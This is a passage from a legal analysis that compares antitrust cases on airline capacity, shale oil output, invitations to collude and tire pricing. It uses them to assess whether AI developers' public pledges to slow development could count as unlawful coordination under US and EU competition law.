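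The developers could use Delta's defense if their files contain similar evidence, such as plans to slow down that they wrote before a rival proposed it. Batten could see the airlines' decisions as ordinary business because most large airlines already charged the fee, and Delta and AirTran each expected it to be profitable. A pause would be harder to defend that way, because developers that stopped training new models at the same time would be giving up revenue to do something that none of their competitors had tried.

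## Airline seats and shale oil: public calls to hold back output

Unlike a bag fee, which is a price, a pause in AI development would limit what companies produce. The closest recent American cases about output involve four airlines and a group of shale oil producers. Executives in both industries publicly praised "discipline", meaning slow growth, and customers sued, alleging that the companies had agreed to grow slowly. Judges have let the main claims in both cases go forward.

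### Four airlines and too few seats

In July 2015 three passengers sued American, Delta, Southwest and United. Others brought similar suits, and a panel of federal judges sent 23 of them to Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2016). The passengers alleged that from January 2009 to mid-2015 the airlines had agreed to limit the growth of domestic capacity, meaning the supply of seats, in order to raise fares. The airlines' executives publicly praised this restraint as "capacity discipline".

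An airline that adds flights on a route pushes down fares for every airline that flies it. Each airline therefore gains when the others hold back, and gains more if it adds flights itself. The developers in the first payoff table face the same problem.

The airlines asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the passengers had not shown any injury. Kollar-Kotelly (2016) refused in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*. She found that the passengers had adequately alleged parallel conduct even by Southwest, which flew a single type of aircraft and had only a "limited ability" to reduce capacity (Carrier Management, 2016).

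American then settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million to avoid the cost of more litigation, according to ch-aviation's *Delta, United must face antitrust class action, court rules*. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the judge gave both settlements final approval in 2019, but that passengers would not be paid until the claims against Delta and United ended.

Delta and United asked for summary judgment. They argued that the evidence did not even show parallel changes in capacity, and that each had good reasons for its own cuts. Demand had fallen, fuel prices had risen and the 2008 financial crisis had followed. Both airlines had also recently emerged from bankruptcy. United called its behavior "perfectly rational Economics 101" (Skift, 2023).

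Kollar-Kotelly denied the airlines' motions for summary judgment in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* in September 2023. She wrote that the passengers had "a fair amount of circumstantial evidence" of a conspiracy and that the airlines had practiced capacity discipline "admittedly and openly", Courthouse News reported. According to BFA Law's *District Court Rejects Airlines' Motions for Summary Judgment*, she held that the passengers had shown a pattern of parallel behavior and at least one plus factor that tended to exclude independent action.

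Her reasoning about self-interest is most relevant to a development pause. Hausfeld, a law firm representing the passengers, says she found credible evidence that the higher profits "hinged on several airlines" acting alike. An airline that cut capacity alone would have lost sales and market share.

Delta had won at this stage in the bag fee case six years earlier. Judge Batten saw nothing suspicious in a firm's dependence on its rivals' prices, while Kollar-Kotelly counted much the same dependence in the passengers' favor. The rulings are hard to reconcile fully, but the risks were different. An airline can drop an unpopular fee overnight, but it needs longer to win back customers after giving up planes and routes.

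The airlines' reasons for limiting capacity also fit some years better than others. Expensive fuel explains why an airline would fly less in 2008. But the passengers alleged that the airlines kept capacity flat while fuel was getting cheaper. An airline that had cut flights because of fuel costs should have been adding some back at that point. Similarly, if an AI developer delays a model because of a security flaw, the flaw stops being a good explanation once the developer has fixed it.

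United said it would appeal or ask the judge to reconsider. The ruling otherwise left the claims against both airlines for trial. By then the case was eight years old, and no jury had heard it.

### What Scott Sheffield said about growth

Scott Sheffield ran Pioneer Natural Resources, the largest oil producer in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. In October 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer for $64.5 billion and to give Sheffield a seat on its board. The FTC reviewed the merger and issued a complaint in May 2024, alleging that Sheffield had tried to coordinate lower output with other American producers and with OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries.

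Many of the remarks in the complaint were public. In 2021 Sheffield predicted that "everybody's going to be disciplined" even if oil reached $100 a barrel. He said shareholders had told him that "if anybody goes back to growth, they will punish those companies". In 2022 he said that publicly traded independent producers were holding back and added, "I'm confident they will continue to stay in line." In April 2024 he said they would remain disciplined even at $200 a barrel.

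The FTC treated the remark about punishment as a threat to other producers. Sheffield's lawyers replied in *Comment on Behalf of Scott Sheffield* (Gelfand, Calsyn and colleagues, 2024) that he was only describing what investors wanted. Both readings are possible. AirTran's chief executive had said what his own airline might do if Delta moved first, whereas Sheffield was predicting what a whole industry would do. But a prediction can also help competitors coordinate. A producer that wants to hold back only if the others do will be reassured when the largest company in the basin says they all will.

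Investors gave Pioneer an independent reason to hold back output. The company had overspent its budget in 2017 and 2018, and oil producers' shares had done badly even when oil prices rose. When Sheffield returned as chief executive in 2019, he visited nearly three dozen of Pioneer's largest shareholders. Almost all supported slower growth and larger payouts, according to his lawyers. Wolfe Research, a stock research firm, had written in 2017 that it would "resolutely oppose aggressive growth targets". The lawyers also pointed out that new wells take about a year to produce oil, by which time a high price may have collapsed.

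#### The private messages

The FTC said that Sheffield had exchanged "hundreds of text messages" with OPEC representatives and officials about the oil market, prices and output. His lawyers replied that almost all of these were mass messages from one government minister, usually containing news articles, and that Sheffield had started only one exchange with an OPEC official.

In one disputed text from June 2020, Sheffield told his son, who ran a smaller producer called Parsley Energy, that he had just been on the phone with the oil minister of the United Arab Emirates and that OPEC and its allies were "upset with Parsley and EOG public statements about bringing on production". EOG is another shale producer. The FTC took this as evidence that Sheffield passed OPEC's complaints on to American companies. Gelfand and colleagues replied that the call was an online seminar with many listeners,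 and cited an entry in Sheffield's calendar. Even if they are right, a chief executive had told a competitor that a cartel disliked its plans to produce more.

Another quotation shows how easily a public remark can be mistaken for a private one. Sheffield said, "If Texas leads the way, maybe we can get OPEC to cut production." The FTC's press release quoted this directly after the sentence about text messages, and Semafor's *FTC plans to recommend a possible criminal case against ex-Pioneer CEO* presented it as something he had written. According to his lawyers, it came from an interview with the magazine *Texas Monthly*.

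In that interview Sheffield was discussing a petition that Pioneer and Parsley made in March 2020, as demand for oil collapsed in the pandemic. They asked the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil production in the state, to consider limiting output. Around that time Sheffield wrote to two Pioneer executives that the price could reach $50 only "if we all cooperate to bring inventories down". His lawyers maintained that he meant cooperation through the regulator, which companies may lawfully ask to restrict output. Without a petition, his words would look like a plan for a cartel. The commission rejected the petition by two votes to one.

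The lawyers counted only two private exchanges in the complaint between Sheffield and executives of other American producers over seven years. One was with his son, and in the other the chairman of a small company called Laredo asked whether shareholders would be "consistent over time on what they want". The lawyers were writing as advocates, and the FTC's majority responded that their account did not always match Sheffield's written messages. But if their count is right, the complaint contained much more evidence of contacts with OPEC than of an understanding among American producers.

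### Why the FTC reversed itself

The FTC challenged the merger under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. It did not accuse Sheffield of fixing output, but argued that a seat on Exxon's board would give him "a larger platform" for urging restraint. It added a claim under Section 5 of the FTC Act because he was also a director of Williams, a gas pipeline company that the FTC considered a competitor of Exxon.

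Exxon settled without admitting anything. The consent order barred it from making Sheffield a director or adviser. It also barred Exxon from appointing most other people from Pioneer to its board for five years. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two in May 2024 and made it final in January 2025, a few days before the change of administration.

Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented both times, joined by Andrew Ferguson. In her second dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she noted that Pioneer, the Permian Basin and the whole country had greatly increased their output. If Sheffield had tried to organize a cutback, she wrote, "he was bad at it". She also objected to using a lawful petition as evidence that he would later break the law.

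Ferguson became chairman, and in July 2025 the FTC set the order aside by three votes to none. It gave its reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*:

- Exxon and Pioneer together had a share of the world oil market in the low single digits, so the merger hardly changed how concentrated the market was.
- The complaint did not allege that either company had colluded or tried to.
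- Sheffield would have had no more power to coordinate the industry as one of a dozen or more directors than he had as a chief executive.
- The complaint contained no facts to show that Exxon and Williams competed.

These objections are mostly to using a merger case against one person's remarks. The commissioners did not decide whether the remarks were lawful. They noted that the complaint had not alleged an invitation to collude, as the FTC had in the 1990s over Stone Container's mill shutdowns. They also wrote that they took Sheffield's alleged conduct seriously and that some communications with OPEC countries might violate antitrust law on their own. The reversal therefore would not stop the FTC from treating an AI executive's conditional pledge as an invitation to collude.

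### The suits against shale producers

Fuel buyers began suing the shale producers in 2024. The consolidated complaint names two executives, Sheffield and John Hess of Hess Corporation, and eight companies, including Pioneer, Diamondback, Occidental and Continental. It contains 54 claims on behalf of people and businesses that bought products such as gasoline, diesel and heating oil.

According to MLex's (2025) summary of their briefs, the defendants argued that the plaintiffs had switched from alleging a global conspiracy run by OPEC to alleging a "purely domestic cartel". The difference mattered because American courts avoid ruling on foreign governments' official acts and on questions that belong to the president or Congress.

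A similar suit had already failed on those grounds. In the spring of 2020, the US government helped broker an agreement among oil-producing countries to cut about 9.7 million barrels a day. Gasoline buyers later sued oil companies, alleging that they had colluded with the US government to limit production. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that suit in *D'Augusta v. American Petroleum Institute* (2024). The decision binds the court hearing the case against the AI developers. It could help the developers if the US government ever negotiates a slowdown with other countries, but it offers much less protection for an understanding that companies reach by themselves.

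On August 31, 2026, Judge Matthew Garcia in New Mexico let most of the shale case proceed, though he has not found that anyone conspired. He concluded that the central claim was about an agreement among American companies, so OPEC's involvement did not prevent him from hearing it, according to PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Must Face Oil Price-Fixing Claims, Judge Rules* (2026). He dismissed some state-law claims and the Sherman Act claim against one producer, Expand Energy. He also ordered limited discovery on whether his court has jurisdiction over Pioneer, Hess and John Hess.

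The judge relied on more than public statements. MLex's *Shale oil companies fail to dismiss US price-fixing case* (2026) quotes his view that "reduced relative output" made a conspiracy plausible when combined with market structure, communications, common ownership and "anomalous output decisions". PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Lose Bid to Toss Oil Price Antitrust Case* (2026) reports his finding that some of the contacts among producers went beyond an ordinary exchange of industry information.

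Common ownership complicates the producers' best defense. The guitar makers won partly because each had separately given in to the same powerful retailer, and the shale producers can argue that each gave in to investors. But a fund that owns shares in several producers gains little when one takes sales from another, and may prefer that they all hold back. Investor pressure could therefore have led each company to slow down independently, or it could have been how they coordinated. Discovery may show whether investors only asked each company for better returns or also assured it that its rivals would hold back too.

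The FTC abandoned its case, but Vickers (2026) observed in *US FTC's oil-deal probes under Biden buoy consumers' private price-fixing claims* that the agency's merger investigations had strengthened the private suits. Even if a later commission withdraws an order, plaintiffs still know about the messages that the investigators found.

### Less than what?

Garcia's word "relative" matters because some of the producers pumped more oil during the alleged conspiracy. The passengers likewise accused the airlines of limiting growth. In both cases, the plaintiffs compare the companies' output with a baseline, an estimate of what they would have produced without an agreement.

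Oil prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, yet American producers did not greatly increase output. The plaintiffs in one of the early shale complaints called this a departure from "historical norms and rational self-interest", as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *"Oil Production Collusion" US Authorities' Statement Sparks Major Class Action Lawsuit Alert*. Shale companies had responded to high prices in the past by drilling, but many had lost money that way, so their past behavior may be a poor guide to what a sensible company would have done in 2022.

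Comparing the accused companies with others in the same market may work better. Sheffield suggested such a comparison himself when he said that private producers behaved differently from public ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output grew at these yearly rates:

| | Before the alleged agreement | During it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public producers | 20 percent | 8 percent | −12 points |
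| Private producers | 18 percent | 15 percent | −3 points |

Both groups faced the same oil price and paid similar amounts for rigs and labor, so the 3-point drop in the private producers' growth is a rough estimate of the effect of those conditions. The public producers' growth fell by a further 9 points. This difference shows that the public companies held back, even though their output rose by 8 percent a year, but it does not show why. An agreement could account for the 9 points, and so could pressure from public shareholders, which private producers do not have.

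Holyoak's argument from rising output is therefore weaker than it sounds. Sheffield's lawyers noted that Pioneer more than doubled its production between 2017 and 2024, which is about 10 percent a year, but a plaintiff could still argue that it would otherwise have grown 15 percent a year. Pioneer also bought Parsley during those years, and buying another company's wells raises the buyer's production without adding any oil to the market.

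### A baseline for AI capability

Airlines can count seats and oil companies can count barrels, but AI capability has no natural unit. A court could consider several measures instead. A plaintiff who could prove an explicit agreement to limit output might not need any of them, because the per se rule doesn't require proof that output fell. Without evidence of an explicit agreement, the plaintiff would first have to show that the developers slowed down in parallel, and then infer an agreement from that. Customers seeking damages would also need to estimate their losses.

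| Measure | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Public and exact | A developer can release a weaker model on time, or hold back a finished one while it trains the next |
| Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model | Countable, and developers keep records | Better methods achieve more with the same compute, and a shortage of chips also reduces it |
| Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests | Closest to what models can do | Scores level off once a test becomes too easy, and each test covers only some skills |
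| Internal schedules | Show what the developer itself expected | Developers may miss their own deadlines for innocent reasons |

The right measure of a slowdown depends on what the developers allegedly agreed to. Because Amodei's proposal would not stop training, compute might keep growing while releases became less frequent. A plaintiff would then find a slowdown in releases but not in compute, and might be counting extra weeks of safety testing that each developer had chosen on its own.

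Whether progress appears to have slowed also depends on the baseline period. Suppose that, in line with the acceleration Amodei described, a developer's models gained 10 points a month on some test in the spring of 2026, 20 points a month in the summer and 15 points a month after the public exchange in September. Using the same accurate scores, the plaintiff's expert would compare the last period with the summer and find that progress slowed by a quarter, while the developer's expert would compare it with the spring and find that progress was 50 percent faster.

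Comparing AI developers that made a pledge with those that did not would be less reliable than comparing public and private oil producers. A private producer can drill whether or not Pioneer does, but AI developers learn from one another's published methods and released models. If the leaders slowed down, some of the others might slow down too because they had less to copy. The gap between the two groups would then understate how much the leaders had held back.

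The plaintiff's best starting point is probably the developer's internal schedules from before the September exchange. If the developer had planned a training run for October but began it in January, the plaintiff could ask who moved the date and what reason they gave at the time. A failed test or a late delivery of chips would suggest an independent decision. A message that the company could wait without falling behind because its rivals were waiting would not prove an agreement, since a firm may lawfully respond to what it sees its rivals do. The plaintiff would still want to know how the company had learned that its rivals were waiting.

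## Valassis, U-Haul and Stone Container: invitations punished without an agreement

If Delta had ignored AirTran's remarks about bag fees, the passengers would have had no claim, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to reach an agreement. But in 1984 the government persuaded an appeals court that proposing an agreement can amount to attempted monopolization. Since the early 1990s the FTC has also pursued invitations to collude under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

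### "I'll raise mine the next morning"

In February 1982 American Airlines and Braniff were competing for passengers at Dallas-Fort Worth airport, where they carried 76 percent of the traffic. *United States of America v. American Airlines, Inc. and Robert L. Crandall* (Davis, 1984) quotes a telephone call between their presidents. Robert Crandall of American complained that the airlines were pounding each other and neither was making any money. Howard Putnam of Braniff asked whether he had a suggestion. Crandall replied, "Raise your goddamn fares twenty percent. I'll raise mine the next morning."

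Putnam answered that they could not talk about pricing. He left his fares alone and gave the government a tape of the call.

The Justice Department sued American and Crandall under Section 2, which does cover attempts. The trial judge dismissed the case because the airlines had not agreed on anything, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed. Davis explained that attempted monopolization requires an intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. If Putnam had said yes, the two airlines would immediately have had a monopoly, so Crandall had done all he could to create one. It did not matter whether Putnam ever meant to accept. Davis added that if the law punished only successful proposals, executives would have a strong incentive to make them, since they would lose nothing if refused. The case ended with a final judgment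 in October 1985, according to the Department of Justice.

This route is open only if the companies could monopolize a market together. Davis insisted that the court was not extending Section 1 to attempts, and Judge Batten later dismissed a similar claim against AirTran and Delta. The theory also fits an AI slowdown badly, because developers that slow down together give every developer outside the arrangement a chance to catch up. Crandall, by contrast, wanted to share the airport with Braniff and told Putnam there was no room for Delta.

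Section 5 of the FTC Act does not require an agreement. The FTC settled at least four cases over invitations to collude between 1992 and 1996, which it listed in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (1998). In one, an executive of Precision Moulding allegedly went uninvited to a competitor's headquarters and told the competitor that its prices were "ridiculously low" and that it did not have to "give the product away". The FTC describes an invitation as a request that a competitor raise its prices, combined with an assurance that the inviting company will follow the increase and not undercut it.

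### Stone Container's closed mills

The FTC wrote that analysis for a case about output. Stone Container was the largest American manufacturer of linerboard, the flat inner and outer layers of a cardboard box. In January 1993 it announced a price increase of $30 a ton, but had to withdraw it when several large competitors did not follow. The company blamed the industry's surplus stock, which tempts manufacturers to cut prices.

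That summer Stone Container shut five of its nine North American mills for two weeks to two months. It planned to produce about 187,000 fewer tons of linerboard, the largest voluntary cut in the American industry's history. To supply its customers, it would buy 100,000 tons from competitors and take 87,000 tons from its own warehouses. Customers would receive as much linerboard as before, while the industry's surplus would shrink by 187,000 tons.

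In its complaint in *In the Matter of Stone Container Corporation* (1998), the FTC described how competitors learned of the plan. The company first telephoned them to ask how much linerboard they had for sale and at what price. Senior executives then called their counterparts to explain the closures and arrange purchases, which executives at that level did not ordinarily do. In these conversations, and in press releases and interviews, the company said that it would close mills and reduce stocks, and that it believed this would support a price increase.

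The FTC found that Stone Container had not closed its mills to reduce excess stock, and that running them would have been cheaper than buying from competitors. The company's chief executive put the cost of the closures at about $26 million, or roughly $139 for every ton it did not make. He also called the strategy an "unqualified success" that had helped to "jump start" an industry-wide price increase in October. While AirTran's economist could dismiss a remark on an earnings call as cheap talk, competitors who saw Stone Container bear this cost had good reason to take the closures seriously.

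Prices rose, but the FTC charged Stone Container only with inviting collusion, so it did not have to prove that any competitor had agreed. The consent order barred the company from requesting, suggesting, urging or advocating that another manufacturer raise or stabilize its prices, and from making an agreement to that effect, but neither ban prevented it from closing mills.

The commissioners approved the order four to one. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (1998) says that the evidence did not show an invitation. Swindle was not convinced that the company had lacked a legitimate business reason. Three commissioners in the majority disagreed with him about the facts but agreed, in words quoted by the FTC, that there is "no implied invitation to collude" when business considerations justify the actions in question.

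That concession would help an AI developer that delays a model to fix a dangerous flaw. Its rivals may notice the delay and decide that they can slow down too, but acting for a good reason of its own does not amount to inviting them to. The concession helps a developer less if it states what it wants from its rivals, because the FTC then does not need to infer an invitation from the delay.

### What Valassis told its only rival

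For more than a decade only two companies, Valassis and News America, published the coupon booklets that came with American Sunday newspapers. Each reached over 50 million households. In June 2001 Valassis raised its minimum price for a full page in a thousand booklets from $6 to $6.30. News America did not follow and took customers from Valassis, which gave up the increase after eight months. By 2004 a price war had pushed prices below $5.

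On July 22, 2004, Valassis held its quarterly call with securities analysts, knowing that News America would be listening. According to the complaint, the FTC's *In the Matter of Valassis Communications, Inc* (2006), its chief executive, Alan Schultz, opened the call with a new pricing plan. Valassis would stop trying to win back a 50 percent share of the market and settle for its current share, in the mid-40s. Its prices would depend on whose customer was asking:

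| Customer | What Valassis would charge |
|---|---|
| Its own | Whatever it took to keep the business |
| News America's | At least $6 for a full page and $3.90 for a half page |
| Shared by both | Whatever it took to keep its existing share, and $6 for anything beyond it |

Valassis had already offered lower prices to four News America customers, and Schultz said those offers would expire on August 1. He said Valassis did not "expect to read the tea leaves", because News America's intentions would soon be visible in the market. If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, he said, "then we will go back to our previous strategy".

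The second row of the table would have let News America raise its prices. Suppose one of its customers, a cereal maker, wants a full page in 50 million booklets. The page costs $250,000 at $5 per thousand and $300,000 at $6. If Valassis will not quote the cereal maker less than $300,000, News America can charge almost that much without losing the order. If News America does the same for Valassis, both can charge their own customers more without losing them.

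The FTC alleged that Schultz had intended to facilitate collusion and had no legitimate business purpose. It noted that Valassis had not given analysts information of this kind before, and that they did not need it and did not report it. The argument is persuasive for the most detailed terms, since only News America could make much use of the expiry date of four offers to its own customers. It is less persuasive for the plan as a whole, because investors in a company whose prices had fallen by nearly 20 percent in three years would surely want to know whether management expected the price war to end.

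According to the FTC's summary, the consent order bars Valassis from colluding with other publishers or inviting them to collude. The complaint did not mention any private contact between the companies, so the case is the best precedent for treating a purely public statement as an invitation to collude.

### "LET BUDGET KNOW"

U-Haul, the truck-rental company, communicated with competitors privately before doing so publicly. Its chairman, Joe Shoen, thought that Budget was undercutting it on one-way rentals. In a company-wide memo in 2006, he told managers either to undercut Budget or to raise their rates to a fair level, and added, "Whatever you do, LET BUDGET KNOW". He suggested that they contact a large Budget dealer and the manager of Budget's own store. According to the FTC, he also had local dealers tell Budget and Penske, another competitor, that U-Haul had raised its one-way rates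 and that they should match them.

According to the FTC's analysis of the case (2010), the campaign included a warning that U-Haul would return its rates to the original level if Budget did not follow.

Budget did not match the increases, and Shoen tried again on an earnings call in February 2008. As Mondaq (2010) summarized the complaint, Budget could learn from the call that U-Haul would raise its rates and keep them up if Budget stayed within 3 to 5 percent of U-Haul's price and did not cut prices to gain market share. If U-Haul charged $500 for a truck, Budget could have charged as little as $475 to $485 without starting another price war.

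U-Haul's investors had reason to ask whether rates were going up. They had much less reason to know the exact price gap U-Haul would tolerate, which Budget needed to know to comply. The memos also made it hard for Shoen to argue that he was speaking only to investors, since he had already told his staff to get the same message to Budget.

The 20-year settlement prohibits U-Haul and its parent company from colluding or inviting collusion and requires them to follow compliance rules. The commissioners approved it 5–0. Three of them called invitations to collude "the quintessential example" of conduct that the FTC should challenge under Section 5 (Leibowitz, Kovacic and Rosch, 2010, *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz, Commissioner Kovacic, and Commissioner Rosch*). They also said that U-Haul's conduct, as the complaint described it, did not also violate the antitrust laws.

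### How far Section 5 reaches

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. When companies have fought the FTC over practices that only Section 5 could cover, they have often won. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants the FTC to use the statute more narrowly, described three of the agency's losses in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026). The appeals courts objected that the FTC had no clear criteria for distinguishing proper from improper conduct, that businesses could not know how to comply, and that the agency's discretion needed limits.

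The most important of these defeats is *du Pont v. FTC* (1984), usually called the *Ethyl* case after another of the companies. The FTC had challenged makers of lead additives for gasoline over practices that made it easier for them to keep prices high. They gave customers early notice of price increases, quoted prices that included delivery and promised some customers any discount they gave to others. The FTC did not claim that the companies had agreed to do any of this. Ethyl had adopted the practices when it was the only manufacturer and had nobody to coordinate with.

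The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, set aside the FTC's order. It held that without an agreement, the agency must show some sign of oppressive conduct. Either an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate reason for the practice would be enough. The FTC evidently wrote its later complaints against Stone Container and Valassis with this test in mind, since each alleged both an anticompetitive purpose and the lack of a legitimate reason.

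The commissioners have also disagreed about how broadly to read Section 5. In 2015 they issued a one-page statement of principles with bipartisan support. A Democratic majority withdrew it in 2021 and adopted a much broader 16-page statement the next year. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Issues New Policy Statement on Rigorous Enforcement* explained that, under the 2022 statement, Section 5 can reach conduct that may "tend to negatively affect competitive conditions", without proof of current harm or anticompetitive intent. The Chamber reported in April 2026 that the statement was still in effect, though it doubted the current commissioners agreed with it. The statement describes what the FTC may try to challenge, but courts do not have to accept the agency's view of the law.

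Recent invitation cases are hard to find, and the latest that the Chamber cited date from 2016. The FTC settled a case against two competitors in August 2026, but they had made an actual agreement. Zillow had paid Redfin $100 million to leave the market for online apartment listings, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026), and the FTC had charged them under Section 1 as well as Section 5. The agency had not accused Scott Sheffield of inviting collusion either.

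At least one commissioner, Mark Meador, wants the FTC to use Section 5 more. In a speech on September 14, he complained that the agency had favored easy wins over "cutting edge enforcement challenges", and he wanted it to bring difficult Section 5 cases that would establish clearer rules (Keith, 2026, *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*). Lawyers at the firm Axinn concluded that companies should expect continued scrutiny, particularly in technology and a few other sectors, according to Law360's *Parsing The Latest Signals On FTC Section 5 Enforcement*.

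Whether the FTC would bring a case against AI developers now depends partly on the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president needs a specific cause to dismiss a commissioner, as the American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) explained. A president could probably block a case if he wanted developers to slow down, or demand one if he wanted them to race. If the FTC does nothing, customers cannot enforce Section 5 themselves, so the subscribers who sued the AI developers must prove an agreement, even if they find a clear invitation to collude.

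### Was Anthropic's pledge an invitation?

In each case behind the FTC's orders, the company addressed an obvious rival, offered fairly specific terms, made its own restraint depend on the rival's response and gave details that hardly anyone else could use. Anthropic's pledge of June 2026 has only some of these features.

| | Stone Container | Valassis | U-Haul | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
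| Addressee | Other linerboard makers, some by telephone | Its only rival, by name | Budget, in private and then in public | Other leading developers, not named |
| Terms | Size of the production cut, but no price | Prices, dates and customers | Highest acceptable price gap | No rate, length or starting date |
| Depends on rivals? | By implication | Yes | Yes | Yes, and on verification |
| Others who could use the details | Customers and investors, for the closures | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | Legislators, employees and customers |

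The FTC's best argument would start from the fact that Anthropic said it expected to slow down if the other leading developers did, rather than merely predicting that it might. There are few enough of these developers that each would know the statement was meant for it. The FTC could cite Anthropic's own case against pausing alone as evidence of purpose, since the pledge was useful only if it changed what competitors did. If they accepted, all of them would develop new models more slowly, and an agreement to limit output is usually illegal per se. Anthropic's concern about safety might not help, because the Supreme Court in *Professional Engineers* rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

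Vague terms would not necessarily protect Anthropic either. Precision Moulding's executive had not named a price. The FTC's analysis of the Stone Container case quoted a leading treatise that warned against demanding "utter clarity" from would-be conspirators, who often use veiled language. Anthropic had also announced that it would bring AI companies together to discuss the subject, and they might have filled in the missing terms there.

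A commitment that a company makes alone can also reassure its rivals. The FTC cited a 1977 case about General Electric, which had promised that if it gave one customer a discount, it would give the same discount to everyone who had bought the product in the previous six months. If it had sold ten machines in that time, a $100,000 discount on the eleventh would cost it $1.1 million, so its competitor could be fairly sure that it would not cut prices. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic promised to admit in September could similarly reassure rivals by making it harder for the company to race in secret. Unlike General Electric's promise, they would also serve a safety purpose.

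Anthropic's position is stronger on the other features. News America could have accepted Valassis's terms immediately by raising its prices for Valassis's customers. A developer that wanted to accept Anthropic's terms could not have known how much to slow down, when to start or for how long, and the verification systems the pledge depended on did not exist. Anthropic also published the sentence in a long essay about the risks of AI systems that build their successors. Legislators could use the sentence to judge whether companies would support a mandatory pause, and employees could use it to judge their employer, whereas Valassis's expiry dates had no comparable audience.

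The pledge also lacks the usual motive. Stone Container, Valassis and U-Haul all wanted customers to pay more. Anthropic might save money in a slower race, but it gave a reason for slowing down that had nothing to do with prices. The FTC would have to show that this reason was a pretext or did not count. Under *Ethyl*, a sincere concern about catastrophic accidents looks like an independent legitimate reason. The FTC would reply that the concern explains why Anthropic might slow down, but not why it needed its competitors to do the same. Anthropic could answer that if the danger comes from the whole industry, one company's pause does little to reduce it.

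#### The argument from free speech

Anthropic could also rely on the First Amendment. How fast companies should develop AI is a political question, and American law strongly protects political speech. That protection does not cover offers to make an illegal deal, so an executive who proposes a cartel cannot escape liability by publishing the proposal as an essay. But in *United States v. Williams* (2008), a criminal case about offers of child pornography, the Supreme Court distinguished proposing illegal activity from advocating it in the abstract. A company may therefore argue that competitors should be free to pause together, even if such a pause would currently be illegal.

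Most of Anthropic's essay is advocacy about what companies and governments should do, but this sentence looks more like an offer, because it states what Anthropic expects to do if its competitors act in a certain way. If Anthropic meant a pause that Congress had authorized or required, it was not inviting anyone to do anything illegal. If it meant a private arrangement, the First Amendment defense is weaker, though the FTC would still have to show that the arrangement would have been unlawful.

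On balance, the June sentence is a poor candidate for a Section 5 case. It has the condition that made Valassis's statement so damaging, but it lacks the terms a rival would need to act on it, and it plainly had readers other than rivals. The FTC might still persuade a company to settle such a case, but it would have more trouble winning in court, where it would have to overcome both *Ethyl* and the First Amendment.

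Amodei's September essay comes closer to an unlawful invitation to collude. In the second step of the plan, he asked developers to coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, and several rivals answered within hours. But he specified no limit for them to accept. He also publicly asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate, which would be unusual for a conspirator and which Valassis had not done.

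The companies' private messages could change this assessment. Shoen's memos showed whom U-Haul wanted to reach, and Stone Container's telephone calls made its press releases look like part of a plan. If the FTC found that a developer had privately asked a rival to delay a model and then published a general essay about pacing, it could treat the essay as a continuation of the request. The FTC can demand such records before filing a complaint, but the subscribers must usually wait for discovery.

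Even a successful case would probably change little about the public debate. An order modeled on U-Haul's could forbid a developer from inviting competitors to limit their work. The First Amendment would require the order to leave the developer free to argue for a pause, ask Congress to impose one and explain its own decisions to slow down.

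## Tires and container shipping: public announcements under European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Europe's main ban on cartels, prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It also prohibits concerted practices, in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. It covers some conduct that American enforcers can reach only through Section 5 of the FTC Act. Since 2024, the same tire makers have had to defend similar public remarks under both European and American law.

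### The tire buyers' suit in Ohio

On January 30, 2024, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, made unannounced inspections of several tire makers. It suspected them of coordinating the prices of replacement tires in Europe, "including via public communications". That June it inspected a consultancy that might have helped them.

American buyers began suing Bridgestone, Continental, Goodyear, Michelin, Nokian and Pirelli that same January, accusing them of fixing US prices from 2020 onward. By their count, the companies announced about 41 price increases in four years, and the average tire became 21.4 percent more expensive. The buyers had no direct evidence of an agreement and relied heavily on earnings calls. In May 2020, for example, Nokian's chief executive said that prices would fall less than the cost of raw materials "if everybody's sensible in this industry". A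 Bridgestone executive said in 2021 that other manufacturers were "feeling this same wind".

Chief Judge Sara Lioi of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the complaints in *In re Passenger Vehicle Replacement Tires Antitrust Litigation* in February 2025. She accepted that the companies had acted in parallel but found too little to suggest an agreement. Some of them had tried to raise prices in 2017 and failed when customers bought cheaper tires. That attempt showed that a company could go first without risking ruin, and inflation during the pandemic explained why later increases held.

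Lioi thought the companies would have made much the same remarks without a conspiracy, because the law requires public companies to tell investors about trends that may affect their revenue. She thought inferring a conspiracy from such remarks would create "an antitrust minefield for publicly traded companies". She found AirTran's statement about following Delta far more suggestive. The tire buyers quoted only one forward-looking statement about competitors, and they misquoted it. They had Bridgestone's chief executive saying that competitors "have to do the same", but the transcript read "have had to do the same", and the executive was discussing production, not prices.

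The judge would have been more suspicious of announcements about output. She contrasted the tire case with one in which chicken producers announced production cuts on earnings calls. Shoppers can buy early if they know a price will rise, but they gain little from hearing that a company will produce less. Closing plants is also hard to reverse, like the oil companies' decisions not to build refineries.

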